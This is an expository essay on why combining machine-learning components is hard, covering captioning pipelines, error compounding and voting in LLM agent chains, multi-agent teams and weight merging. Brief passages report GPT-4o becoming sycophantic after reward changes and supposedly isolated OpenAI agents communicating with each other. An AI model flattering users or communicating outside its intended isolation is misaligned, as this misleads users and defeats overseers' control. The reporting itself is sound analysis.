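Nushi and colleagues wanted to know which part of the system was worth improving. They paid people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to rate the captions for 1,000 photographs on a scale of 1 to 5, and counted a caption as satisfactory if most raters gave it a 4 or 5. To simulate a better part without building one, they had other workers correct a part's output by hand, for example by deleting objects that were not in the picture, and fed the corrected output into the rest of the system. The most elaborate version cost at most $1,850.

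| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, with a net loss of seven captions in 1,000. That loss could be chance, but adding activity corrections to object corrections also lost eleven. Nushi and colleagues traced the problem to the language model, which could not always form a sensible sentence from a correct verb and produced phrases like "A woman holding an office".

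Their clearest example is a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed "computer", and the caption put the bear on top of a computer. When the researchers supplied a corrected list, the new caption was worse, describing "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear". Bears in glasses are rare in captions, so the language model had added a person to wear them. It had done roughly what its designers wanted, producing a likely sentence from the words it received.

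Fixing one part can make the tax program's output worse too. Suppose the income part and the deductions part each report £1,000 too much. The errors cancel, so fixing only one makes the return wrong. But a programmer can find the other error by checking that part against the tax rules, and once every part is correct, so is the return. The captioning system offers no such assurance, because there is no agreed standard for when its language model is correct.

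These failures were a minority. Nushi and colleagues describe the deterioration among previously satisfactory captions as slight, though they published averages rather than a count of the captions that each repair spoiled. The combined gain was also surprisingly close to the sum of the separate gains. The three repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points separately, a total of 27.5, and 29.1 points together. A team could have estimated the combined effect quite accurately from the separate ones, but not the effect on any particular photograph, and it would still have needed to run the whole system to measure the separate effects. The system's designers had wrongly expected the detector to be the best place to start.

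### Why compactness did not help

These models were small by present standards. Several years after the captioning system appeared, Kästner and colleagues described machine learning as finding models with "millions of parameters". Each part also had a narrow task. The error in the teddy-bear caption came from the simplest of the three models, whose parameters are weights attached to patterns of words.

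Advocates of compact models could answer that millions of parameters are still far too many, since ARC could not fully explain a network with 432. That is a fair reply about the detector and the ranker. For the language model, though, someone could at least look up which weights counted against a bear in glasses. This would explain the sentence and help to predict others, but it would not settle whether the model should treat such a bear as unlikely, as it probably should for most photographs.

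ARC's network is also a problem for Kästner and colleagues' explanation, because it has a perfect one-line specification but does not always meet it and is still hard to reason about. Missing specifications therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Kästner and colleagues allow for this, noting that even with a strict definition of a correct answer, people expect a learned model to get some answers wrong, whereas a single wrong tax return counts as a bug in tax software. In their view, often nobody can define the right output, and even when somebody can, training does not guarantee that the model will produce it. Neither problem depends on the number of parameters.

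### Parts that adapt to each other's mistakes

Learned parts can also come to depend on one another in ways nobody intended. Sculley, Holt and colleagues described this from their experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They call it entanglement and summarise it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers change one input to a model, training may alter the importance of all the others.

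A model with two parameters is enough to show this. Suppose it estimates a temperature as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are readings from two thermometers with independent errors of equal variance. The best weights are ½ and ½. If we replace the first thermometer with one that has a quarter of the error variance, the best weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The best weight for the second thermometer falls even though that thermometer hasn't changed.

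That change is harmless, but others are not. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, a model trained on its readings will learn to subtract two degrees. If somebody then fixes the thermometer without telling anyone, the model's estimates will be two degrees too low. Sculley and colleagues warn that engineers often stack such corrections, training a second model to correct the first and a third to correct the second. Eventually the system can reach what they call an improvement deadlock, in which making any one part more accurate makes the whole system worse.

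Voting systems can suffer in a similar way. Suppose three models vote on ten yes-or-no questions. Each gets three wrong, but no two models miss the same question, so the majority is always right. Engineers then replace the first model with one that misses only two questions, both of which the second model also misses. The new model is right 80% of the time instead of 70%, but the majority is now wrong on those two questions, so the vote's accuracy drops from 100% to 80%.

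Sculley and colleagues do not measure how common these problems are, but their explanation fits that of Kästner and colleagues. A programmer who uses a documented function relies on its documented behaviour, whereas a learned model fits the actual output of the component that feeds it, including mistakes, so correcting a mistake can break the system. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the old signal until someone has checked the new one, but the copy goes out of date.

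OpenAI had a similar surprise in spring 2025, when it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Its early assessment was that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

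In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make its coding agent, Claude Code, less wordy. Together with other changes to the agent's instructions, this made its code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but that broader tests afterwards found a 3% drop. Neither company had changed the size of its model.

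### Ordinary programs interfere with each other too

The tax program example makes ordinary software look better specified and easier to combine than it usually is. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most programmers work with informal or incomplete specifications, and that parts which work separately often clash when combined. Software engineers call this feature interaction and have studied it since at least the 1990s, when telephone companies found that call forwarding and call waiting could both try to handle the same call on a busy line.

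Even two tiny add-ons for the blogging program WordPress can conflict. One replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley add-on runs first, it breaks the weather tag by replacing its last two characters. Better specifications would not easily prevent this. If both add-ons required the author's original text as input, nobody could use them together. If each had to accept text that any other add-on might have altered, little could be guaranteed about the output of either. Testing every combination is also impractical, since thirty add-ons can be combined in over a billion ways, including 435 pairs.

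Specifications are even harder to write for devices that share a physical space. A heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window may each work as intended while the fan blows the heated air out of the window. Engineers could specify each device's effect on the room only if they knew the layout of the house and what all the other devices were doing.

Each add-on is compact in every sense that matters here, so these examples count against compactness as a sufficient condition for composition. They also count against specifications as a strictly necessary one, because blogs and smart homes mostly work. Kästner and colleagues credit three kinds of precaution:

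- **Isolation** limits what parts can do to each other. Android largely prevents apps from reading one another's files and makes them communicate through controlled channels.
- **Default resolution rules** settle conflicts that nobody foresaw. If the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map in a self-driving car call for different speeds, the car can adopt the lowest.
- **Integration tests** check the parts together. The weather add-on could come with a test that it still produces a weather report whichever other add-ons are installed.

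All three can work with learned parts. Baidu's self-driving system Apollo contains 18 learned models, and some of its components exist to combine the outputs of others. But a default rule works only if one kind of error is safer than another, and captions have no equivalent of choosing the lowest speed. The captioning system's ranker also chooses between imperfect suggestions, but it learned from examples how to choose, so it has no specification either. Where people can write formal contracts between parts, those contracts would give firmer guarantees.

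### Does size still matter?

Researchers can separate specification from size by keeping the model fixed and changing only what they ask of it. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Decomposition Tax*, using pipelines that solve mathematics problems in stages, with the same language model at every stage. When each later stage received only the previous stage's output, Google's 12-billion-parameter gemma-3 solved 15.0% of the problems in a four-stage pipeline. It solved 55.5% when every stage could also read the original problem, and 79.5% in a single step without a pipeline.

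Much of the loss came from one vague instruction. In a three-stage version, the first stage had to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", which left out how the quantities were related. This pipeline scored 36.5 points lower than one whose stages could all see the problem. When the researchers told the first stage to include "every relationship stated between them", the loss fell to 7.0 points. The same addition reduced the loss for all nine models tested on that set of problems. The networks did not change, so their size cannot explain the difference.

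Bu and colleagues also found a modern counterpart to the teddy bear. In a pipeline that lost information between its second and third stages, they showed the original problem to the second stage alone. This only added information, but on one of the two problem sets the final answers got worse for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7 points. Showing the problem to the third stage worked better every time. They also tried to use the kinds of instructions involved to predict which stages would lose accuracy. On new pipelines, a simpler rule predicted better in three of the four cases where the two rules differed, and the fourth was void. These results all come from mathematics, and their limited evidence from another kind of task suggests smaller losses.

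Large models can combine well when each one's job has a checkable answer. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one model finds a question in a long table and another answers it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right question but thought 10.9 was smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro could do the arithmetic but often picked the wrong question. When Claude found the question and Gemini answered it, the system got everything right, whereas the best single model in both roles got 30% right. The researchers designed that task to show the effect, and mixing models gained only 5 to 11 points on four established benchmarks. They report that improving one part often, but not always, improves the whole.

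The method depended on judging each part by its own job. With GPT-4o mini in both roles, replacing either model alone did not improve the final answers, so a search based only on those answers got stuck. The search could continue when another language model was also used to judge whether the first part had found the right question. Being able to check a part separately is the tax program's advantage on a small scale, and here it was possible with models far larger than those in the captioning system.

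Size could make matters worse if larger models do more things that nobody asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which Kästner co-wrote, tested 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as mentioning visas in travel advice. When the instructions left a requirement out, models still met it almost always in 41.1% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini did so about a fifth more often than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, possibly because it reasons before answering. This helps until someone replaces the model. Large declines after an update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones, and one update to GPT-4o made its output 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because performance fell by up to 19% as the list grew.

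Some models tolerate awkward combinations well. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to an agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work. On questions that require facts from several articles, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions. The best combination beat the full set by 32% for that model, by 19% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and by almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding reflection to tools lowered the smaller Llama's score but raised the larger one's.

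That is the most direct evidence that size can help with composition, but it is weak. Liu ran the 70-billion-parameter comparison only once, the gap it found could be due to chance, and the models differ in more than size. The four extra parts also didn't hurt Claude Haiku 4.5's performance, but they barely improved it.

A larger model can also pick up bad habits from a smaller one. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the model partway through long tasks, such as planning a trip, and gave the new model a record of the work so far. A 27-billion-parameter model did worse after taking over from a 4-billion-parameter one than when it did the whole task itself. The same pattern appeared across the models they tested, even when the earlier steps had succeeded and failed in exactly the same places. In the shopping tasks, the larger model checked its work less after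 taking over, almost as rarely as the smaller one had. Its average score over three kinds of task was 23.7 with the full record and 29.9 with a summary. The designers had meant the record to convey facts about the task, but it also conveyed a way of working. This helped when the small model took over from the larger one. The small model scored 28.6 with the full record and 14.7 with a summary.

Larger models might at least help people find the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced this as a task for language models, which read the log of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, found that the best recent models name the right step in 52% of short logs and 39% of long ones, which average 29 steps. They see no consistent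 trend in accuracy with model size, and there is none among the small open models. But the best commercial models scored more than twice as high as any of the small ones, so capability seems to help. The small models also contained more information about the faulty step than their answers showed. One with 7 billion parameters named the right step in 13% of short logs, but a simple classifier reading its internal signals found it in 48%.

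## How errors build up and are corrected in chains of models

The longer a chain of models runs, the more likely it is that some step will ruin the result. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that a mistake at one step makes mistakes elsewhere neither more nor less likely, and that the task succeeds only if every step does. The chance of completing *s* steps is then

$$P(\text{success})=p^{s}$$

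A model that is right 99% of the time would look excellent on most tests. But if it has to carry out every step of a chain, its chance of finishing without a mistake is about 50% for 69 steps, 37% for 100 steps, and effectively zero (about 10<sup>−4365</sup>) for a million. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, the model could make only about one mistake in 1.4 million steps.

This is simple compositional reasoning. The formula gives the chain's behaviour from one number per part, regardless of the part's size. If the assumptions hold, people can reason about a chain of enormous networks as easily as about a chain of lookup tables. In practice, all the assumptions are wrong to some degree.

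### Where the formula goes wrong

The accuracy of a chain depends on whether its steps fail on the same cases, as well as on how often each step fails. If ten steps are each right in 90% of cases and their errors are independent, multiplying their accuracies shows that the chain is right about 35% of the time. If all ten steps fail on the same hard cases, the chain is right 90% of the time, and if exactly one step fails on each case, it is never right. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which studies agents that work out value-added tax, uses this product formula only as a baseline because errors may not be independent. One wrong classification can distort later decisions about jurisdiction, tax rate and exemptions, so errors often come in clusters. Handing work from one agent to another also adds errors.

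Many errors also do no lasting harm. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs of agents that search for information and write up an answer. So *p* has to mean the chance that a step does not ruin the run, which is harder to measure than the chance that the step is correct. This chance also depends on the other parts of the chain, since a later step may catch the mistake.

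The third assumption is that *p* stays the same throughout. A single agent working on a long task has to read a growing record of what it has already done, and language models tend to make more mistakes as their input grows. Dividing the task among several agents keeps each record short, but each new agent must rely on a summary that may leave something out. Anchan and Sen (2026) built a mathematical model of this trade-off in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*.

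Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Its chance of making a mistake on a transaction is about 1% at the start, 5% by the twenty-second and 19% by the hundredth. A fresh agent starts at about 1%, but every handover has a 2% chance of losing something essential. These figures are plausible guesses, not measurements. With them, one agent completes 100 transactions without a mistake about once in 50,000 attempts. Using a new agent for every transaction raises the success rate to 5%, and using a new agent for every five raises it to 16%. If handovers can lose information, it is therefore a mistake to divide a task as finely as possible.

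The same trade-off explains why some theorems seem to contradict one another. Anchan and Sen recount that Tran and Kiela proved that a single agent does at least as well as a team with the same budget whose members pass summaries, because a summary cannot contain more information than the original. Their proof assumes that the single agent perfectly uses a long record. Tang and colleagues proved that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer, but their team calls a model several times at each step, while their single agent makes only one call.

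Anchan and Sen then tried their model on a real ledger task. They measured how fast one language model's error rate rose with the length of its record, and how much accuracy was lost in a handover. From these two measurements they predicted that teams of five-step agents would beat a single agent on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. The teams won each time, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the prediction. Because the prediction used no data from runs of the complete team, it shows that people can sometimes deduce roughly how a system of opaque networks will perform from separate measurements of its parts. However, Anchan and Sen tried only one task and one model, and they didn't test their most interesting prediction, that a single agent would do better on ledgers shorter than about ten transactions.

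### A million steps without a mistake

Even a small error rate makes a very long chain almost certain to fail unless something corrects the errors along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simple vote can be enough. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models that have to produce the whole list of moves usually manage five or six disks, and with more, their success rate soon drops to zero.

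The researchers' system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. Each call to the language model covers a single move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. It returns the next move and the new positions, which go into the next call. It never sees the rest of the history.
2. The system asks for the same move several times, until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
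3. Before counting a vote, the system checks the answer for signs of confusion. If it is too long or in the wrong format, the system discards it and asks again.

To see how much the vote helps, suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the hardest case for voting. Any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image in which every vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. If the original contains *n* wrong votes, it has probability *p*<sup>n+k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, and its mirror image has probability *p*<sup>n</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>n+k</sup>. The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>k</sup> times as likely as the second, whatever *n* is. Those are therefore the odds in favour of the right answer, which gives

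$$P(\text{right answer wins})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

Raising this to the power *s* gives the chance that a whole chain is free of errors. For a model that is right 99% of the time:

| Lead required (*k*) | Wrong decisions | Chance of a million steps without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Effectively zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
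| 4 | 1 in 96,059,602 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead adds roughly one call per step and makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer, so the chain can be 99 times as long for the same risk. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The method relies on voting on small pieces of the task. If each call covered a thousand moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if all thousand moves matched. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would get all thousand right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the total cost would rise more than ten-thousandfold by Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

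For the full puzzle they used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and required a lead of three votes. Tests of several models on random moves from the puzzle had shown that relatively small models without special training in reasoning made about as few mistakes as more advanced ones. With so many moves to pay for, even a reasoning model that never erred would have cost more, and using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars. The run took at least three answers per move, or over three million in all, and every one of the 1,048,575 moves was right. The great majority of moves needed only the first three votes. A simpler rule, under which the first answer to collect three votes wins, would also have got every move right.

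Answers of normal length were wrong about once in a thousand times, but answers longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) were wrong about one time in ten. Long answers were so rare that discarding them in the third step hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding them mattered because confused answers tended to occur on the same moves. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. With a generous length limit, this happened on many more moves, especially when a helper program repaired badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them.

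### What the puzzle made easy

The Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to this method because the model did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Every prompt contained a strategy with two rules for choosing each move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program could do the same, but they wanted to test execution separately from insight. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the project, likewise describes the achievement as flawless execution of a known plan.

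In a smaller experiment, agents also had to decide how to divide the work. Some proposed ways to split a long multiplication into simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system combined the results. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. That is encouraging, but writing a legal brief has no standard breakdown like the one schoolchildren learn for multiplication.

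Each move also had a single correct answer that the researchers could compute in advance, so they could measure *p* before paying for the full run. Having a single answer also let the system count votes by exact match. This would not work for captions, since two good captions may not share a word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but the calculation would then have to account for the judge's mistakes too.

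A program that can check each answer makes voting unnecessary. If the checker is perfect, the system can try again after every failure, and a model that is right 99% of the time needs an average of only 1.01 calls per step. Voting until one answer leads by four takes about 4.1 calls and still leaves some risk of error. MAKER used a little of this checking. Its formatting checker also rejected any answer that did not list each of the twenty disks exactly once, which tests content as well as format. Voting is therefore most useful when people can recognise two answers as equivalent but have no easy way to tell whether either is right.

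The result weakens the argument that large networks cannot be composed. Each part had a compact job, with a few lines of input and a specification of two rules, but the network doing the job was not compact. OpenAI has not said how many parameters gpt-4.1-mini has, but the cheapest model in the comparison, gpt-oss-20B, has 20 billion, about 46 million times as many as the ARC network that nobody could fully explain. To plan a chain of a million calls, the researchers needed to know how often the model made a mistake on this job and whether its mistakes were independent, but nothing about its parameters.

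The third premise of the argument from size is that large networks have no short and useful summary. That may be true of everything such a network can do, but in this case an adequate summary existed of what the network does with one kind of input. Advocates of compact models could fairly reply that the summary existed only because people had made the task so small. That supports half of their case, but not the half about parameters.

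### Mistakes that the voters share

Errors may not be independent if every vote comes from the same network. The clearest example in the MAKER run was move 10,241, which took 18 votes, far more than any other move. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg's list began with 14 and ended with 2. In the wrong answers that the researchers published, the model treated disk 14 as the top disk and put disk 13 on that peg, which was illegal because disk 2 was on top.

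Two wrong answers received votes, and both came from this misreading. They differed in whether the 13 came at the start or the end of the peg's list. Votes counted as equal only if the move and the new positions both matched, so the misreading's votes were split between two answers, which probably helped the right one. The researchers later drew more samples and confirmed that the right answer's lead kept growing. They could not explain why this move was so much harder than similar ones.

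Adding votes does not correct errors that all the answers share. Anchan and Sen show this with a simple model in which each answer is wrong with probability ε and the errors of any two answers have correlation ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The error rate never falls below ρε, however many votes the system takes. If ε is 1% and ρ is 0.1, this floor is one error in a thousand steps, and a chain of a thousand steps succeeds only 37% of the time. To succeed at least as often, a chain of a million steps would need a floor of about one in a million or lower.

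A preliminary test could easily miss a problem of that size. Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. They took this as a sign that errors were sufficiently independent. But zero in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 moves with two wrong votes in the full puzzle. The successful run is much better evidence than the preliminary test, though only for this puzzle and this model.

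Different models can still make the same mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) studied three models that decide how bets on real events turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time, but the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and voting was less accurate than that. Two such models would both be wrong on about 3% of questions if their errors were independent, but on about 12% if the correlation were 0.6. DeepSeek and Llama had the most similar errors, possibly because their training data overlapped.

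These correlations arise without contact between the models, but contact can also undermine independence. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating with one another. Multiplying error rates together requires knowing that the parts are separate, and a diagram of the intended connections does not establish that.

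### When teams help and when they get in the way

Most teams of agents split a job into roles and talk to each other rather than voting on tiny steps, and whether this helps varies widely. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, expanded in 2026) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same overall computing budget.

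| Task | Success of a single agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office work with many software tools | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Working from a command line | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Planning how to craft objects in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

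On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They did best at financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. In the crafting game, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

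MAKER succeeded at a strictly sequential task divided into a million pieces, and its result differs from the crafting results partly because of what passed between the pieces. In the Towers of Hanoi, a model needs only the positions of the twenty disks and the last move to continue, so a handover loses nothing unless the model copies the positions wrongly. Kim's agents had to compress what they knew into messages under a fixed budget. MAKER also had no such budget and could use as many votes as it needed. A sequential task can be divided, but this becomes hard when its current state does not fit into a short, complete description.

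Kim and colleagues found that single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and teams of independent agents on 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many. Teams in which a coordinating agent reviewed the others' work failed on 53.7%. The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed, and Kim and colleagues estimated them from the text that the agents generated.

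"Independent" here means that the agents worked separately and the system then joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. Such a team does redundant work but has no way to benefit from it. The comparison supports checking results in some way before combining them, but it does not show how well independent agents would do if they voted.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their measurements to predict how well a given team would do. On combinations left out of the fitting, it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success. A much simpler formula, based only on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounted for 36%. In the full formula, the measure of error amplification had no statistically detectable effect of its own (*p* = 0.658, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). The full formula correctly predicted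 the best team structure for 87% of the held-back combinations, but these came from the same six kinds of task, and it predicted success rates poorly on a kind not used in the fitting.

The study's best-supported finding is that teams of agents help little when a single agent already performs well. Once a single agent's success rate passed about 45%, adding agents tended to worsen results. This threshold held in 15 of the 16 cases the study examined on software repair and command-line work. Teams may now be less useful in general, because newer models are much better than those in the study and single agents pass the threshold on many more tasks.

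### Small models or large ones?

If a chain works because each model has a narrow task, using large models may waste money. Belcak and colleagues took this view in "Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" (2025). Meyerson and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that industry is moving towards small models that each handle one narrow subtask, to improve reliability and reduce cost.

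Under the voting formula, using a less accurate model can make sense if it is cheap enough. Suppose a cheap model is right 90% of the time, and a model that costs ten times as much per call is right 99.9% of the time. To complete a million steps with at least a 95% chance of success, the cheap model needs a lead of eight votes, which takes about ten calls per step. The expensive model needs a lead of three, which takes about three calls. The whole job therefore costs about a third as much with the cheap model, even though it makes a hundred times as many mistakes per call.

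Voting stops working when a model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model is right 45% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 55%, requiring a lead of eight votes picks the right answer only 17% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes the result worse. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a weak model misinterprets something, it will keep making the same mistake, and its low price is then no advantage. The case for small models is therefore strongest where people have already divided the work into steps that a small model usually gets right. A person or another system still has to divide the work.

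On tasks divided less finely, Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every kind of team. In a preliminary test on web searches, teams that mixed strong and weak models under a coordinator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the strong model. Strong models also mattered more as workers than as coordinators. This counts against the common plan of putting one large model in charge of many small ones. It fits the design of Belova and colleagues somewhat better because their coordinator is small, although their specialists are small too.

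OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. An internal OpenAI model found the proof, and the company published a version that a computer can check. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the work took 10,000 agents 88 hours. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the model as a small specialist, and it would be surprising if it were one. Whatever problems very large networks have as components, they did not prevent thousands of copies from contributing to one result.

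A search for a proof also has different arithmetic from a chain in which every step must succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a checker recognises a correct proof, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^{n}$$

If *q* is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 99.995%. Extra attempts can only help, because the checker discards failures. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't when agents share partial results, so it is at best a rough guide to what OpenAI's team did. But it suggests why such a team would use the most capable model available. If a smaller model had a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the key idea, 10,000 attempts would raise that to only one in 100,000. Voting among the attempts would not help, because the right answer would almost never be among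 them.

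## Joining trained networks through their weights and internal signals

Agents that send each other text remain separate networks. Engineers can also join networks more directly, either by merging their parameters (weights) or by feeding the internal signals of one network into another. Most of the evidence suggests that these methods do not work worse as networks grow, which counts against size being the obstacle to composition. But nearly all of that evidence comes from networks that already had a great deal in common.

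### Why the average of two good networks can be useless

The simplest way to merge two networks of the same shape is to average them parameter by parameter. A network with two hidden units (neurons between the input and the output) is enough to show how this can go wrong. Suppose it computes the absolute value of a number *x*. One unit computes max(0, *x*), the other computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. Two training runs could find this solution with the units in opposite orders:

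| Network | Weights into units 1 and 2 | Weights out of units 1 and 2 | Output for *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| B | −1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The average outputs 0 whatever the input. If we swap B's two units first, its parameters match A's exactly and the average works perfectly.

Every layer of a larger network has the same freedom. Let *W*<sub>ℓ</sub> and *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> be the weights and constants that produce one layer's signals, *W*<sub>ℓ+1</sub> the weights that read those signals, and *P* a matrix that reorders the units. The network computes the same function after the change

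$$W_\ell' = P\,W_\ell,\qquad b_\ell' = P\,b_\ell,\qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$$

because the next layer undoes the reordering. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of such reorderings at about 10<sup>3498</sup> for a network with three layers of 512 units.

They reorder B's units before averaging to bring its parameters as close as possible to A's. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so one of their methods finds the best order for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. This takes seconds to minutes and needs no training data. Another method pairs units that respond to the same inputs.

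### What extra width does

Researchers judge a merge by its loss barrier. If *L* is the loss, a measure of a network's errors, and θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the two sets of parameters, the barrier is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

A barrier of zero means that no blend of the two networks does worse than the originals do on average. Ainsworth and colleagues achieved this with independently trained networks that recognise handwritten digits. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks of ordinary width still had a barrier after alignment, but it fell to zero as the researchers widened the networks. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, alignment cut the barrier by 67%, and the researchers suspect that wider networks would remove the rest. They also constructed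 two solutions for which no reordering removes the barrier, so success depends on which solutions training finds.

Networks may not need alignment if they are wide enough. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged the weights of independently trained image classifiers at 16 or 32 times their usual width without reordering their neurons. The averaged networks lost only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points of accuracy.

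The absolute-value network shows how this can happen. Suppose A and B each have four units, but A uses only the first two and B only the last two. Averaging the networks halves every incoming and outgoing weight in use, so each pair of units contributes a quarter of the right answer and the merged network outputs half of it. A classifier chooses the category with the highest score, so halving all the scores does not change its choice, and a single correction factor restores the scale.

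Real networks do not divide their units so neatly, but Ito and colleagues found a similar effect. The weights in their wide networks respond to only a few of the possible patterns of signals, so each network is mostly unaffected by the other's signals and the merged network behaves as if the two networks' outputs were combined by a vote. When the researchers reduced the pressure in training to keep weights small, the weights responded to more patterns and averaging stopped working. Width therefore helps because much of it goes unused, and the networks can be described fairly briefly despite their many parameters. The effect appears only in networks far wider than the task requires, so Ito and colleagues kept to simple image datasets.

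### Adding up what training changed

People who merge language models seldom start from independent training runs. They take copies of one base model and fine-tune them, which means training each copy further on a narrower task. The copies begin with their units in the same order, so the problem of reordering largely disappears. Ilharco and colleagues introduced a way to combine such copies called task arithmetic. If θ<sub>0</sub> stands for the base model's parameters and θ<sub>i</sub> for those of the *i*-th specialist, then

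$$\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i$$

The difference τ<sub>i</sub> is the task vector. The formula gives the plain average of the specialists when λ = 1/*n*. Subtracting a task vector makes the model worse at that task, which is useful for removing an unwanted ability.

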